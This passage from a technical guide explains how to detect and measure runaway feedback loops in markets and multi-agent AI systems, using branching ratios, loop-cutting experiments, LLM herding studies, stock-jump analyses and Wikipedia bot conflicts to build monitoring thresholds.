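The loop gain here is how far a given amount of selling lowers the price, multiplied by how much forced selling a given price drop causes. Suppose selling $100 million of an asset lowers its price by 0.5%, and each 1% drop forces sales of $150 million. The first $100 million then triggers $75 million more, so the gain is 0.75. Total sales come to $400 million by the formula for family size. If half the waiting buy orders disappear and each sale moves the price twice as far, the gain becomes 1.5. Sales then keep growing until the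 vulnerable positions run out or new buyers arrive.

This calculation requires a list of positions and the prices at which software will sell them, but not a record of an earlier crash. Positions are often spread over several exchanges, and no exchange has the whole list. The amount of forced selling per 1% drop also varies, because many traders may have chosen similar limits.

Crypto markets had a very large cascade on 10 and 11 October 2025, after President Trump threatened an extra 100% tariff on Chinese goods. The data firm CoinGlass counted more than $19 billion in forced liquidations within 24 hours. It warned that the real total was probably much higher, because the exchange Binance reported only one liquidation order per second. This limit is especially harmful to an estimate of n, because if 50 forced sales occur in one second and the feed shows one, the log is missing most of the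 cluster being measured. The tariff threat explains how the selling started, but not how much of it was a reaction to earlier forced sales.

### Using the branching ratio in a specification

The branching ratio can distinguish two systems that look equally busy. The average event rate is μ / (1 − n), so both of these groups of agents handle 1,000 events an hour:

| | From outside, per hour | n | Total per hour | Total if n rises by 0.05 |
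|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 500 | 0.5 | 1,000 | 1,111 |
| Group B | 100 | 0.9 | 1,000 | 2,000 |

A ceiling on the event rate would treat groups A and B alike, although a small increase in n doubles group B's activity and barely affects group A's. A specification could therefore also set an upper limit on n. It would have to state the event type, the window length and how the background rate may vary, since each can change the estimate of n.

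A limit on n can't replace the other conditions. The model counts events regardless of size or direction, so n doesn't indicate whether prices are falling or how much damage each event does. A stable estimate also requires many events. The price fall in the Flash Crash lasted about 13 minutes, so a 30-minute window would have mixed it with calmer trading. A sudden burst of outside news can also inflate the estimate when it is needed most.

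A high n does not establish cause either. In a Hawkes model, "triggered" means only that an event tends to follow another more often than the background rate predicts. Suppose ten agents never see one another's messages but all read the same news feed, and each posts one comment a few seconds or minutes after every update. If the log leaves out the feed, each group of ten comments looks like one outside event followed by nine responses. An analyst would estimate n at about 0.9, even though no comment caused another. Logging the feed as a separate event type would correct the error, but this works only for outside inputs that someone recorded.

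## Testing by experiment whether the loop causes the change

In a simulation, an engineer can test whether a loop causes a change by cutting the feedback, running the same situation again and seeing whether the change still happens. She doesn't have to infer the cause from the order of events in a log. If ten agents still post ten comments after every news update when none of them can read the others' comments, the comments aren't replies to one another.

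### How to cut a loop

The test compares a closed-loop run, in which agents see one another's outputs, with an open-loop baseline, in which they don't.

1. Run the closed loop and record everything that comes from outside, such as orders, wholesale prices, web pages and random seeds.
2. Restore the starting state and rerun with the same outside inputs, but change what each agent sees of the others. The engineer can hide their outputs, hold them at an ordinary value or play back a recording.
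3. Repeat both versions many times and compare the spread of outcomes, since even unchanged reruns of language-model agents can separate.
4. If the change followed an outside shock, run both versions without the shock as well.

The recording should come from a run of the same market without the shock. If it came from the run that went wrong, deterministic agents would reproduce that run exactly, and the change would seem not to need the loop.

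Restarting a run can also affect the outcome. *ReplayRCA* (2026), a method for finding the action that made an agent fail, corrects for this with a placebo. It restores the state before the suspect action, substitutes a different action and lets the agent continue five times. For the placebo, it does the same with the agent's original action, then subtracts the placebo's success rate from the substitute's. In a loop test, the placebo would be a rerun that sends the agents' real outputs through the replay software. *Language as Trait, Politeness as Strategy* (2026), a study of agents playing a social-deduction game, reduces noise by reusing stored model responses up to the first altered speech, so its replays can't differ before then.

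### How much of the change to credit to feedback

Suppose two shops sell the same product for $100, and a surge in demand leads each to add $30. Each shop also adds 90 cents for every dollar by which the other's last price exceeded $100. With the loop cut, both shops see a recorded price of $100 and charge $130. With the loop closed, their prices go to $130, $157 and $181.30, and eventually level off at

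100 + 30 / (1 − 0.9) = 400

| Price rise | Loop cut | Loop closed |
|---|---|---|
| No surge | 0% | 0% |
| Surge | 30% | 300% |

Cutting the loop removes 270 of the 300 percentage points, so 90% of the rise depends on feedback. Removing the surge removes all 300, so 100% of the rise depends on the surge. The shares add up to 190% because most of the rise needs both causes.

The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result, averages what each cause adds across every order in which the causes can be introduced. The loop adds nothing if it comes first and 270 points if it comes second, an average of 135. The surge adds 30 points if it comes first and 300 if it comes second, an average of 165. The loop therefore gets 45% of the credit. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) similarly uses Shapley values to divide the blame for a failed run among steps that interact. For an engineer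 deciding whether to break the loop, the 90% matters more, because it is the part of the rise that she could have prevented.

Hiding every output removes ordinary one-way influence as well as the loop. Cutting one link at a time separates the two. If the second shop could see the first shop's price but the first could not see the second's, the first would charge $130 and the second $157. Of the second shop's $300 rise, $30 is therefore its own response to demand, $27 comes from following the first shop once, and the remaining $243 requires a closed loop.

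### Lowering the coupling in steps

A single cut shows that feedback matters, but not how close the system is to running away. To find out, the engineer can vary the coupling s, the share of the normal influence that agents have on one another. For prices, she can show each agent a blend of the real value, with weight s, and the recorded one. Text can't be averaged like this, but she can pass on each message with probability s. For the two shops, the price rise in percent is 30 / (1 − 0.9s):

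| Coupling s | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.9 | 1 | 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price rise | 30% | 39% | 55% | 92% | 158% | 300% | 3,000% |

At s = 1.11 the loop gain reaches 1 and prices never level off. The engineer can find this point without causing a runaway by plotting 1 divided by the price rise against s. The points lie on a straight line that reaches zero at s = 1.11. This works only while the agents' responses are close to linear.

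In other loops, nothing happens until the coupling passes a threshold. *The Urn of Hill, Lane and Sudderth* (2025) describes customers who each consult three earlier choices between two products. A customer follows the majority of the three with probability p and otherwise takes the other product. If one product's share is slightly above 50%, its chance of having the majority is 1.5 times as far above 50%. The next customer's choice therefore deviates from 50% by 1.5 × (2p − 1) times as much as the share did. That factor is 1 at p = 5/6. Below this value, market shares return to 50% each. Above it, one product stays ahead with a share of

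(1 + √((6p − 5) / (2p − 1))) / 2

This is 69% at p = 0.85 and 85% at p = 0.9. An engineer who tested only p = 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 would see the market tip but couldn't say where between 0.8 and 0.9 the tipping began.

Runs close to the threshold must also be very long. At p = 0.8 an early lead fades, but it halves only after the total number of choices grows about a thousandfold. A lead after 100 customers would still be about half as large after 100,000, so a shorter run could easily make it look permanent.

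### The Music Lab and its language-model version

The best-known experiment of this kind used people. For *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006), Salganik, Dodds and Watts recruited 14,341 participants for an online market, the Music Lab, with 48 songs by unknown bands. In each of two experiments, some participants joined an independent world without download counts. The rest joined one of eight worlds that showed how often earlier participants in the same world had downloaded each song. The first experiment shuffled the songs for each participant. In the second, the eight worlds sorted them by download count. Visible counts made the songs' success more unequal and less predictable, and sorting strengthened both effects.

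Hashemi and colleagues adapted this design for language models in October 2026. For each of 13 models, they ran one independent world of 1,440 agents and 16 influence worlds of 720 agents each. Eight influence worlds showed recommendation counts beside a shuffled list, and the other eight showed the counts and sorted the list by them. The experiment used 12,960 agents per model and 168,480 in total. The independent world is the open-loop baseline, and the two kinds of influence world are two steps of a coupling sweep.

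They used three main measures:

- Departure from independent judgment is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the sum over all songs of p × ln(p / q). Here p is a song's share of recommendations in an influence world and q its share in the independent world. (They add half a recommendation to every song's count to avoid dividing by zero.) If two songs had equal independent shares but ended at 80% and 20%, the divergence would be 0.19.
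- Unpredictability is the average difference in a song's share between two influence worlds, over all 28 pairs of worlds and all 48 songs.
- Self-correction is the change in rank correlation with the independent world between the first and second halves of a run. A positive change means that later recommendations came closer to the independent ranking.

All 13 models departed significantly from their own independent judgment in both kinds of influence world. The eight non-reasoning models departed 2.4 times as far as the five reasoning models when the lists were shuffled and 3.2 times as far when they were sorted. Sorting increased the departure in every model except Claude Sonnet 4.6.

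With sorted lists, unpredictability averaged 0.0239, compared with 0.0028 between random halves of the independent worlds. Making one influence world match another would require moving, on average, about 57% of its recommendations to different songs, versus about 7% for two halves of an independent world. Non-reasoning models were nearly twice as unpredictable as reasoning models.

Models with higher scores on a general intelligence index also departed less. The rank correlation was −0.85 with sorted lists and −0.55 with shuffled ones. The reasoning models averaged 32.0 on that index and the others 11.4, so 13 models are too few to tell whether reasoning itself or general capability made the difference.

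The results don't depend on very random output. When Hashemi and colleagues lowered the temperature of the non-reasoning models from 1.0 to 0.7, the average departure rose slightly. Letting agents read 12 songs instead of four reduced the average departure from 1.19 to 0.75 across all models, so part of the effect comes from the limit on how many songs an agent can examine.

### Whether early errors correct themselves

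Van de Rijt (2019) explains in *Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes* that an inferior option can stay popular only under a demanding condition: the next person must choose it with a probability at least as high as its share of past choices. Suppose 15% of people would choose option A on their own, but by chance 95% of the first choices went to A. If people settle halfway between their own preferences and the crowd's, the next person has a 55% chance of choosing A. A's share then falls, which weakens its influence on later choices.

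Van de Rijt introduced the method of comparing first and second halves to look for this pattern in the Music Lab data. Hashemi and colleagues repeated the comparison and found that people had moved toward the independent ranking in 15 of 16 worlds. The average correlation rose from 0.63 to 0.77 with shuffled songs and from 0.58 to 0.66 with sorted ones. Among language models, some worlds moved toward the independent ranking and others moved away from it, and the changes averaged close to zero with sorted lists.

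A change near zero can mean that errors persisted or that there was little left to correct. Van de Rijt estimated a ceiling for the correlation by comparing samples of downloads from the independent world with that world's overall ranking. In the second half, these samples reached 0.79 for the shuffled experiment and 0.75 for the sorted one. People came close to the ceiling with shuffled songs and less close with sorted ones. A similar ceiling for each model would make its result easier to interpret. With shuffled lists, GPT-5's final shares had a correlation of 0.89 with its independent ones, so it had little room to improve. Gemma 3 4B had much more room, with a correlation of 0.12 for sorted lists. Hashemi and colleagues also note that correction might occur in longer runs.

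A more direct test is to plant an error and watch what happens to it. In *Leading the Herd Astray*, a 2008 experiment with 12,207 participants, Salganik and Watts inverted the songs' popularity partway through, so that the least downloaded song appeared to be the most popular. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time. Yet van de Rijt found that the worse song's lead shrank in all 20 pairs where the swap had favoured it. These findings are compatible because a false lead can win a song extra downloads even as it shrinks. An engineer can run the same test on agents by editing a shared count or price halfway through a simulation.

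### How far the human comparison goes

Hashemi and colleagues found that language models on average departed from independent judgment about nine times as far as people did with shuffled songs and four times as far with sorted ones. With sorted songs, GPT-5 came close to the human figure, while Gemma 3 4B exceeded it more than eightfold. Correlations between songs' shares give a more mixed picture:

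| | Independent shares, shuffled | Independent shares, sorted | First 30 participants, shuffled | First 30 participants, sorted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.74 | 0.56 | 0.32 | 0.72 |
| Reasoning models | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Non-reasoning models | 0.49 | 0.34 | 0.87 | 0.93 |

The first two columns compare influence worlds with the independent world. By this measure, reasoning models did as well as people when the lists were shuffled and better when they were sorted. The last two columns compare the choices of the first 30 participants with all later choices in the same world. High values in these columns don't necessarily indicate herding, because the models' independent preferences were already much more concentrated on a few songs than people's were. Early and late agents would often have agreed without any influence, and calculating the same correlation within the independent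 world would show how often.

The tasks also differed between people and agents. People listened to songs instead of reading lyrics, sampled as many as they liked instead of exactly four, and downloaded songs instead of recommending them. In the shuffled condition, people saw the songs in a grid, while agents saw them in a list.

Even in the independent world, people favoured songs near the top of the list, while most models chose almost evenly from the whole list. *Social influence leads to the formation of diverse local trends* (2021) cites a later experiment in which position had twice the effect of social influence. In a sorted list, some of what looks like human herding may therefore be people choosing songs because they are near the top. Krumme, Cebrian and colleagues (2012), in *Quantifying Social Influence in an Online Cultural Market*, concluded that the counts affected which songs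 people sampled, but not whether they downloaded a song after hearing it. For such reasons, Hashemi and colleagues call the human figures a qualitative benchmark and recommend repeating the experiment with people under matching conditions.

### Why independent judgment isn't the truth

Agents may be right to depart from their independent judgment. An agent that can read only four of 48 songs has good reason to consider what hundreds of others recommended. Van de Rijt suggests that early Music Lab participants missed many of the best songs because they didn't know which to try, and that later ones used the popularity counts to find them. *On the Optimality and Predictability of Cultural Markets with Social Influence* (2015) shows in a mathematical model that if the list is sorted by quality, popularity counts always make the market more efficient and the outcome is predictable.

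Questions with known answers let experimenters measure error directly. Hu (2026), in *One Axis, No Brake*, tested groups of language-model agents on multiple-choice questions. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, groups that started mostly right reached a correct consensus 71–100% of the time. Groups that started mostly wrong did so 0–32% of the time, and increasing the group from 6 to 24 agents didn't help. The same kind of feedback can therefore spread correct answers in some groups and mistakes in others. A comparison with independent answers shows only that the agents changed their answers, not whether the new answers were right. The self-correction test has the same limit, since it would count a return to an early mistake as a correction.

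### Where the comparison goes wrong

Replayed inputs can stop making sense once an agent behaves differently than it did in the recording. If a recorded buyer says "I accept your offer of $40" after the seller has offered $60, the seller may cut its price or ask what the buyer means, and neither response would occur in a real negotiation. *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) replaces one of a chatbot's earlier answers with a neutral placeholder and replays the user's later messages, so it treats the measured effect as conditional on those messages. Prices and counts are easier to replay than conversation. For text, an engineer should read a sample of the replays and discard everything after the first message that no longer fits.

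Agents may also behave differently because an input is missing. For example, a repricer that finds no competitor might raise its price to the maximum. The open-loop run would then show a large rise, and the experiment would underestimate the effect of feedback. If hiding the outputs gives different results from replaying ordinary ones, the missing input is affecting the agents.

*Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* (2026) argues that a language-model agent given the same prompt behaves the same way alone as in a population, whereas people may not. But cutting a loop changes the prompt. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025), groups of 24 agents had to settle on one of two words. Interaction sometimes strengthened the agents' initial preference, sometimes reversed it and sometimes created one where they had none. *When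 Is Emergent Consensus Real?* (2026) finds that an agent's pull toward one neighbour's opinion isn't enough to predict how a group behaves when each agent has several neighbours, so the pull has to be measured in the same kind of group.

Copies of one model may all drift in the same direction because they share habits, and this can look like feedback, just as the effect of a news feed that all agents read can. De Nobili (2026), in *Collective Alignment in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, placed identical agents on a grid, where each answered yes or no after seeing its four neighbours' answers. In the models studied, agreement came mainly from the model's own bias toward one answer. *Competing Influence in LLM Populations* (2026) warns that such a bias can be mistaken for persuasion. An open-loop run with the same number of rounds reveals the bias, because the drift continues when the agents can't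 see one another's answers.

Shared shocks don't distort the comparison as long as they are identical in both runs. If agents look up live web pages, a rerun an hour later may miss the news that affected them the first time, and the engineer would wrongly attribute the difference to the loop. The opposite error occurs when an input that seems external depends on the agents. For example, if the two shops' orders push up the wholesale price, a recording from the closed-loop run includes that increase. Replaying it raises prices even with the loop cut, so the engineer attributes the rise to outside causes when the shops caused it. To avoid this error, the simulation has to include the wholesaler as another agent in the loop.

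## Judging rapid change from records alone

An engineer who has only records, such as last year's stock prices, can't rerun events with the feedback removed. The engineer must infer from the records whether the agents' reactions to one another produced a rapid change and, separately, whether the change was justified. A change produced by feedback may be justified, as when sellers who copy one another raise a price to the level that a shortage requires. An unjustified change may still begin with real news, as when a minor report sets off an absurd price.

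### Four kinds of evidence

Four signs can suggest that a change was justified, but each can mislead in both directions, as these invented cases show.

| Sign | Runaway it would miss | Justified change it would condemn |
|---|---|---|
| An outside event came first | A supplier raises a $10 wholesale price by 20 cents, and two repricers then chase each other to $2,000 | A college puts a book on its reading list in a private email, and the price rises with demand |
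| The change matches cost or demand | Purchasing agents stock up because the price is rising, so recorded demand rises too | A price rises today because buyers expect a shortage next month |
| Activity started suddenly, then faded | A loop runs its course in ten seconds, and a log with one reading a minute shows a single jump | Demand for snow shovels builds up as a storm approaches and tails off afterwards |
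| The change lasted | A runaway price reaches the seller's maximum and stays there | Generator prices rise during a three-day power cut, then fall back |

An event that precedes a change is weak evidence of what caused it if such events are frequent. Suppose an analyst accepts any relevant event in the hour before a change as its cause. If these events occur at random times, about 4% of unrelated changes would seem to have a cause with one event a day, and about 34% would with ten. Comparing the size of the event and the change, as well as their timing, helps because a 2% rise in cost can justify a price rise of about 2% but not a price of $2,000.

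A reversal appears in the records only after it has happened. The fly-book price showed no sign of reversing until 19 April, so an analyst can use the reversal to help label old runs but not to stop a live one. A single gap in the records can also remove several signs at once. If the log leaves out both the college's email and the bookshop's sales, the analyst will find neither an event nor a rise in demand, but shouldn't count the two absences as independent reasons for suspicion.

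### Price jumps without news

Stock markets offer a large test of the first sign, because exchanges and news agencies both record times precisely. *Stock price jumps* (Joulin, Lefevre and colleagues, 2008) matched one-minute price changes in American stocks with news from Dow Jones. It counted a change as a jump if it was more than four times the average size over 120 minutes. In 149 days, about 165 stocks jumped 177,674 times, or seven to eight times a day each. Dow Jones published 6,443 relevant items in the same period. Even if every item had caused one jump, news would account for less than 4% of the jumps. The chance of a jump only about doubled in the two minutes after an item, so most items caused none.

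Company news leaves out events that affect many stocks, such as changes in interest rates, so Joulin and colleagues treated every minute when roughly 10% of the stocks jumped together as if it contained news. Those minutes accounted for only 13% of individual jumps. Adding joint jumps within industries raised the share to 21%.

These shares depend on what counts as a jump. The number of jumps larger than s times the average falls roughly as s⁻⁴, but the number with news falls only as s⁻²·⁷. *The endogenous dynamics of markets* (2010) extrapolates these curves and finds that jumps with news would begin to outnumber those without at about s = 60, far beyond the observed range. Extending the curves back from that point gives about 3 jumps with news for every 100 without at s = 4, and about 7 at s = 8.

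Christensen, Oomen and Podolskij (2026), in *Fact or friction*, examined individual orders at millisecond precision and found that true jumps are rare. Analysts who use coarser data, such as one-minute records, often mistake a burst of volatility for a jump. A fast feedback loop could produce such a burst, but so could many traders reacting to the same news.

Researchers disagree about how many price jumps news explains. *Why have asset price properties changed so little in 200 years* (2016) calls it an "inevitable conclusion" that most jumps are self-inflicted, because so few follow news. *The Arrival of News and Return Jumps in Stock Markets* (2019) cites other research finding that jumps are likely to occur shortly after information arrives.

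It is risky to conclude that a rapid change was self-generated because no news was found, since a news feed is never complete. The largest joint jump reported in *Riding Wavelets* (Aubrun, Morel and colleagues, 2024) came at 14:13 on 24 September 2019, when 248 stocks jumped in the same minute. Nancy Pelosi had just announced a formal impeachment inquiry into President Trump, but the study's labels did not capture this because they were based on company news and a calendar of major US announcements.

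Private information is even harder to detect in the records. Joulin and colleagues argue that a trader with a valuable secret would trade in a way that hides it, and that the largest trades and the largest price changes rarely coincide. Single well-informed traders are therefore unlikely to cause most jumps, but a leak that reaches many traders at once could still cause them, as could a trader who has to act quickly before an announcement.

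### The shape of a jump

If news feeds are incomplete, the shape of a change might still indicate its origin. Marcaccioli, Bouchaud and Benzaquen (2021), in *Exogenous and Endogenous Price Jumps Belong to Different Dynamical Classes*, compared jumps in 300 New York stocks from 2015 to 2019 with Bloomberg news. They scaled each one-minute price change by recent volatility and the usual pattern for that time of day, then grouped jumps that occurred in quick succession into clusters. To reduce the effect of unrecorded economic news, they dropped clusters that overlapped with clusters in more than 30 stocks. Of the remaining 106,680 clusters, 1,073 (1%) began between one minute before and four minutes after the start of a group of news items.

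On average, jumps near news came abruptly, while volatility before the others rose slowly for up to 75 minutes. To describe the decline afterwards, they fitted

volatility = N / tᵖ + d

where t is the number of minutes since the jump, d is the normal level and N sets the size of the excess. The exponent p was 0.68 after news and 0.40 otherwise. By these fits, the excess takes about 8 minutes to fall to a quarter of its one-minute value after news, and about 32 minutes without news.

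A Hawkes process predicts similar exponents if its branching ratio is close to 1. If an event's effect fades as the delay raised to the power −(1 + θ), the exponent p is 1 − θ after an outside shock and 1 − 2θ after a self-generated one. Setting θ to 0.3 gives 0.7 and 0.4. The model also predicts that self-generated jumps build up and fade symmetrically. In the data, though, the excess one minute after a jump without news was about 2.5 times the excess one minute before. Marcaccioli and colleagues suggest that some of these jumps may have had outside causes that were missing from their database.

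A single jump is much harder to classify than an average of many. Marcaccioli and colleagues fitted the curve to 5,782 clusters, 321 of them near news, and trained a statistical model to tell these from the rest by their exponents and asymmetry. They trained it on 80% of the clusters and tested it on the other 20%, repeating this for 1,000 random splits. Given one cluster of each kind, the model would rank them correctly about 72% of the time. A cut-off could then classify roughly two thirds of each kind correctly, but because so few clusters are near news, only about one in ten of those it labelled "outside-driven" would actually be near news.

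Aubrun and colleagues classified 37,452 price jumps without using news. The jumps came from about 300 American stocks between 2015 and 2022, and each record included an hour of price changes on either side. They described each jump with 42 numbers by comparing its record with wavelets, short wave-like patterns that can be stretched to detect changes over a few minutes or most of an hour. An analysis of how these numbers varied together pointed to three main differences: whether activity was stronger before or after the jump, whether the price turned back around it, and whether a trend continued through it.

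Only 4.3% of these jumps came within three minutes of recorded news, yet about half had more activity afterwards than before, as jumps with outside causes usually do. Part of the gap arises because Aubrun and colleagues kept joint jumps within industries, which Marcaccioli and colleagues had excluded. Aubrun and colleagues argue that many of these joint jumps spread by contagion. In their account, one stock jumps after a build-up, traders in other stocks react to it as they would to news, and those stocks then jump suddenly without any news.

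The evidence for contagion includes large joint jumps in which most but not all stocks have the outside-driven shape. Noise can easily produce this pattern. If each outside-driven stock had a 5% chance of looking self-generated, a joint jump of 50 such stocks would have a 92% chance of including at least one that looked self-generated. Better evidence comes from the 20% of joint jumps in which no stock had the outside-driven shape, although about three quarters of those involved only two stocks.

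To check the method, Aubrun and colleagues applied it to artificial series with known asymmetry, and it sorted them correctly. That confirms that the method measures shape, but the same shape can have several causes:

| Activity around the jump | Usual interpretation | Another possible cause |
|---|---|---|
| Sudden start, gradual fade | Outside news | A rogue algorithm, or a reaction to another stock's jump |
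| Gradual build-up, gradual fade | Self-generated | News that leaked early |
| Gradual build-up, quick end | Self-generated, without aftershocks | A scheduled announcement that turned out not to matter |

The rogue algorithm is the most worrying entry for an engineer, because the shape test would miss the fault she is looking for. A price reversal also doesn't establish whether a jump came from outside news or from traders reacting to one another. Prices tended to reverse after jumps of nearly every shape, except the most strongly outside-driven ones, and traders can overreact to real news as well as to one another.

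### The dispute over Wikipedia's bots

Even correctly classifying the cause of every change would not show whether a change was justified. Two studies of Wikipedia used much the same kind of record and reached opposite conclusions on that question.

*Even Good Bots Fight* (Tsvetkova, García-Gavilanes and colleagues, 2016) studied 1,549 bots in 13 language editions of Wikipedia, mostly from 2001 to 2010. It looked for reverts, which are edits that undo someone's work by restoring an earlier version of a page. On English Wikipedia, each bot reverted other bots 105 times on average over the ten years, while each human editor reverted other humans three times. But bots make far more edits, and reverts were a smaller share of edits for bots (0.2%) than for humans (7.9%).

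Tsvetkova and colleagues then followed each pair of editors over time, adding 1 to a score when the first reverted the second and subtracting 1 when the second reverted the first. The score climbs steadily if only the first editor reverts, and moves up and down around zero if both do. Among English bot pairs with at least one revert, 46% had reverted in both directions, compared with 9% of human pairs. A bot pair's reverts were typically about a month apart, and some exchanges lasted for years. The researchers concluded that well-meant bots may end up in "continuous disagreement", which wastes resources. They also noted that most of these reverts came from bots that maintained links between language editions, and that the conflict had probably ended after 2013, when Wikidata, a central database, took over those links.

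In *Operationalizing Conflict and Cooperation between Automated Software Agents in Wikipedia*, Geiger and Halfaker (2017) examined what reverts between bots did, using 561,936 reverts on article pages in seven languages from 2001 to 2016. Half undid an edit that was at least 62 days old. In 94% of cases, the reverted bot never reverted the other bot on the same page, and only 1.5% of reverts belonged to exchanges of more than two reverts.

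The low figure doesn't contradict the 46%, because the two studies counted different things. Tsvetkova and colleagues tracked pairs of bots across the whole encyclopedia, so if bot A undid bot B's edit on one page and B undid A's on another, the pair counted as mutual even though neither revert was a response to the other.

Geiger and Halfaker, both experienced Wikipedia editors, then read individual edits, approval requests and discussions to find out what the bots were for. They used what they learned to write more than 60 text patterns, sorted the reverts by matching these patterns to the summary attached to each edit, and checked random samples by hand. Maintaining links between languages and repairing redirects (pages that forward readers to an article under another title) accounted for 95.8% of the reverts. For example, when people renamed the article on relations between Japan and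 the United States and later changed the name back, two bots running the same code updated the redirects each time, and the second bot's update counted as a revert of the first.

The researchers' most cautious estimate is that at most 4% of the reverts were conflicts between bots. The figure drops to about 0.5%, or 3,007 reverts, if it includes only reverts that had no routine explanation, were made within 180 days, and came from pairs of bots that reverted each other more than once on a page. That filter could miss slower conflicts. Edit summaries can also be wrong. A bot called CyberBot II was supposed to add archive links to references, but a bug made it delete parts of them, and its edits were still labeled as rescues. AnomieBOT kept repairing the damage, and the two bots reverted each other 41 times in four days on one page.

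Neither size, speed nor repetition separates the good cases from the bad:

- Between 5 and 25 March 2013, Addbot undid 146,614 contributions by other bots. It was removing links that Wikidata had made redundant, and Wikipedia's Bot Approvals Group had approved the task.
- When an administrator locks a page, one bot adds a notice, and another removes it when the lock expires. On pages that administrators lock often, this can go on for years, and the notices are correct each time.
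- Mathbot wrote links in a longer form than necessary, FrescoBot shortened them, and Mathbot restored the longer form at its next daily update. They made 41 back-and-forth reverts from 2010 to 2012 over a difference that readers couldn't see.

The locked pages and the link format produce almost the same record, in which one bot repeatedly adds what another removes. To tell them apart, an analyst has to know that a notice should be present while a page is locked and at no other time. This is a reference value, a standard that the recorded quantity should meet. Speed, size and repetition can show that a change deserves a closer look, but an analyst needs a reference value or a stated purpose to call it unjustified.

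Part of the dispute is over which standard to use, and that choice is partly a value judgment. Geiger and Halfaker count the redirect repairs as cooperation because both bots were meant to make every redirect work. Someone who cares mainly about wasted effort could object that bots did the work, undid it and did it again. Geiger and Halfaker answer, correctly, that the people who renamed the article caused the repetition, but the bots still repeated the work.

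### Dynamical and purpose-based definitions

A purely dynamical definition of failure is based only on how the state variables move and how strongly the agents respond to one another. For example, any loop gain that stays above 1 for five rounds might count as a failure. A purpose-based definition also includes what the system is for, or a reference value that the variable should stay close to.

A program can apply the dynamical definition without information about anyone's goals. Two analysts with the same data and settings get the same result, and the owner of a runaway system can't excuse it afterwards by inventing a purpose. A dynamical condition can also trigger an alarm before any harm occurs. Defenders of the definition could add that the Wikipedia counts were a poor dynamical analysis, because the notice bots respond to administrators' locks and not to each other, so they don't form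 a loop.

That reply works for the notice bots, but some loops are useful. Two agents that bargain over a price respond only to each other's offers, and their owners want them to. People care about growth and oscillation because of their effects on budgets, prices and articles, and a definition without a purpose leaves those effects out. But if the definition includes a purpose, somebody has to choose it, and buyers, sellers and website owners may want different things.

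A genuine shortage tests both definitions. Suppose a fire closes a pump factory, and the remaining stock will last until the next delivery only if the price rises from $100 to $180. In one run the price settles at $180, while in the other the sellers' rules keep raising it by 20% per round.

| Round | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price settles | 100 | 120 | 144 | 173 | 180 | 180 | 180 |
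| Price runs away | 100 | 120 | 144 | 173 | 207 | 249 | 299 |

A dynamical condition such as "growth above 10% for three rounds in a row" flags both runs in round 3. The two price traces are still identical at that point, so no condition on these prices alone could tell the runs apart. A purpose-based condition could cap the price at 10% above a reference, the price at which stock lasts until the next delivery. The cap here is $198, so the condition passes the first run and flags the second in round 4. Without the fire, the reference would have stayed at $100, and the same condition would have flagged the climb in round 1. The engineer has to calculate the reference from stock and delivery dates, because a reference based on rivals' prices would rise with the runaway.

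The $180 price is right only if price should decide who gets a pump. If the product were a medicine, a health service might prefer to hold the price at $100 and supply the sickest patients first, and by that standard the first run fails too.

The other test case is a large legitimate task. Suppose a company asks an agent to translate 10,000 documents, and the agent starts helpers that start further helpers, so the number of agents doubles every round and reaches 256 in round 8. In a useful run, each agent finishes ten documents per round. In a faulty run, the new helpers only check one another's work, and the whole group finishes ten documents per round. A growth test on the number of agents flags both runs in round 3. Output per agent distinguishes them because it stays at ten in the useful run and falls to 0.04 by round 8 in the faulty one.

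The dynamical definition would thus count a useful run as a failure, but the purpose-based one can be too lenient. If the stated purpose is only to finish documents, a run passes even if it costs more than the translations are worth or takes computing power that other people need. The purpose has to include limits on spending and computing power, and a growth alarm is still useful for catching problems that nobody anticipated.

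Addbot's operator, Adam Shoreland, had stated in his request for approval that the bot would check whether Wikidata already covered an article and remove only the links listed there. A program could test every removal against that rule, however many there were.

A written purpose doesn't help when the owners disagree about it. Mathbot's lists of mathematics articles included links that Wikipedia's guidelines discouraged. Mathematics editors used these links to coordinate their work, but other editors ran bots that replaced the links. The dispute took two months and 17,500 words of debate to settle. Mathbot's public lists then followed the guidelines, and the bot kept separate lists for the mathematics editors.

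## Setting thresholds, with a worked specification

People who agree on a system's purpose still have to choose numbers, such as how fast a price may grow, over how many days, and how large a swing must be to matter. The effects of these choices are easiest to see on traces short enough to check by hand.

### Four price traces

Suppose a shop buys a product for $60 and sells it for about $100, and records both figures once a day. Here are four things that could happen:

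- Trace A: The price grows by a factor of 1.2684 a day, as in the fly-book loop, while the cost stays at $60.
- Trace B: The cost jumps to $180 on day 10, and the shop raises its price to $300 on day 12.
- Trace C: After a disturbance, the price deviates from $100 by +40, −20, +10 and −5 on days 1 to 4, then stays at $100.
- Trace D: The price falls by 5% a day until it is below $60, which takes ten days. The next day it goes back to $100 and starts falling again.

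The engineer wants a specification that flags A and leaves B and C alone. What it should do with D is less clear.

She starts with an alarm for average daily log growth above 0.10 over five days, a total rise of about 65%. Trace A meets the condition on day 5, as soon as the log is long enough, when the price is $328. But Trace B also meets it on day 12, because ln(300/100) / 5 is 0.22. The shop has only kept its usual markup, so this is a false alarm.

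The obvious remedy is to test the ratio of price to cost, which is 1.67 both before and after the change. It doesn't work, because the ratio dips in between:

| Day | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 | 15 | 16 | 17 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price | 100 | 100 | 100 | 300 | 300 | 300 | 300 | 300 | 300 |
| Cost | 60 | 180 | 180 | 180 | 180 | 180 | 180 | 180 | 180 |
| Ratio | 1.67 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 1.67 | 1.67 | 1.67 | 1.67 | 1.67 | 1.67 |
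| Average log growth of ratio | 0 | −0.22 | −0.22 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0 |

On day 15, the condition compares the normal ratio with the dip five days earlier and raises an alarm, although the price hasn't moved for three days.

The engineer therefore also requires the ratio to be more than twice its starting value. The rule then doesn't flag B, whose ratio never rises above its starting value, but still flags A on day 5.

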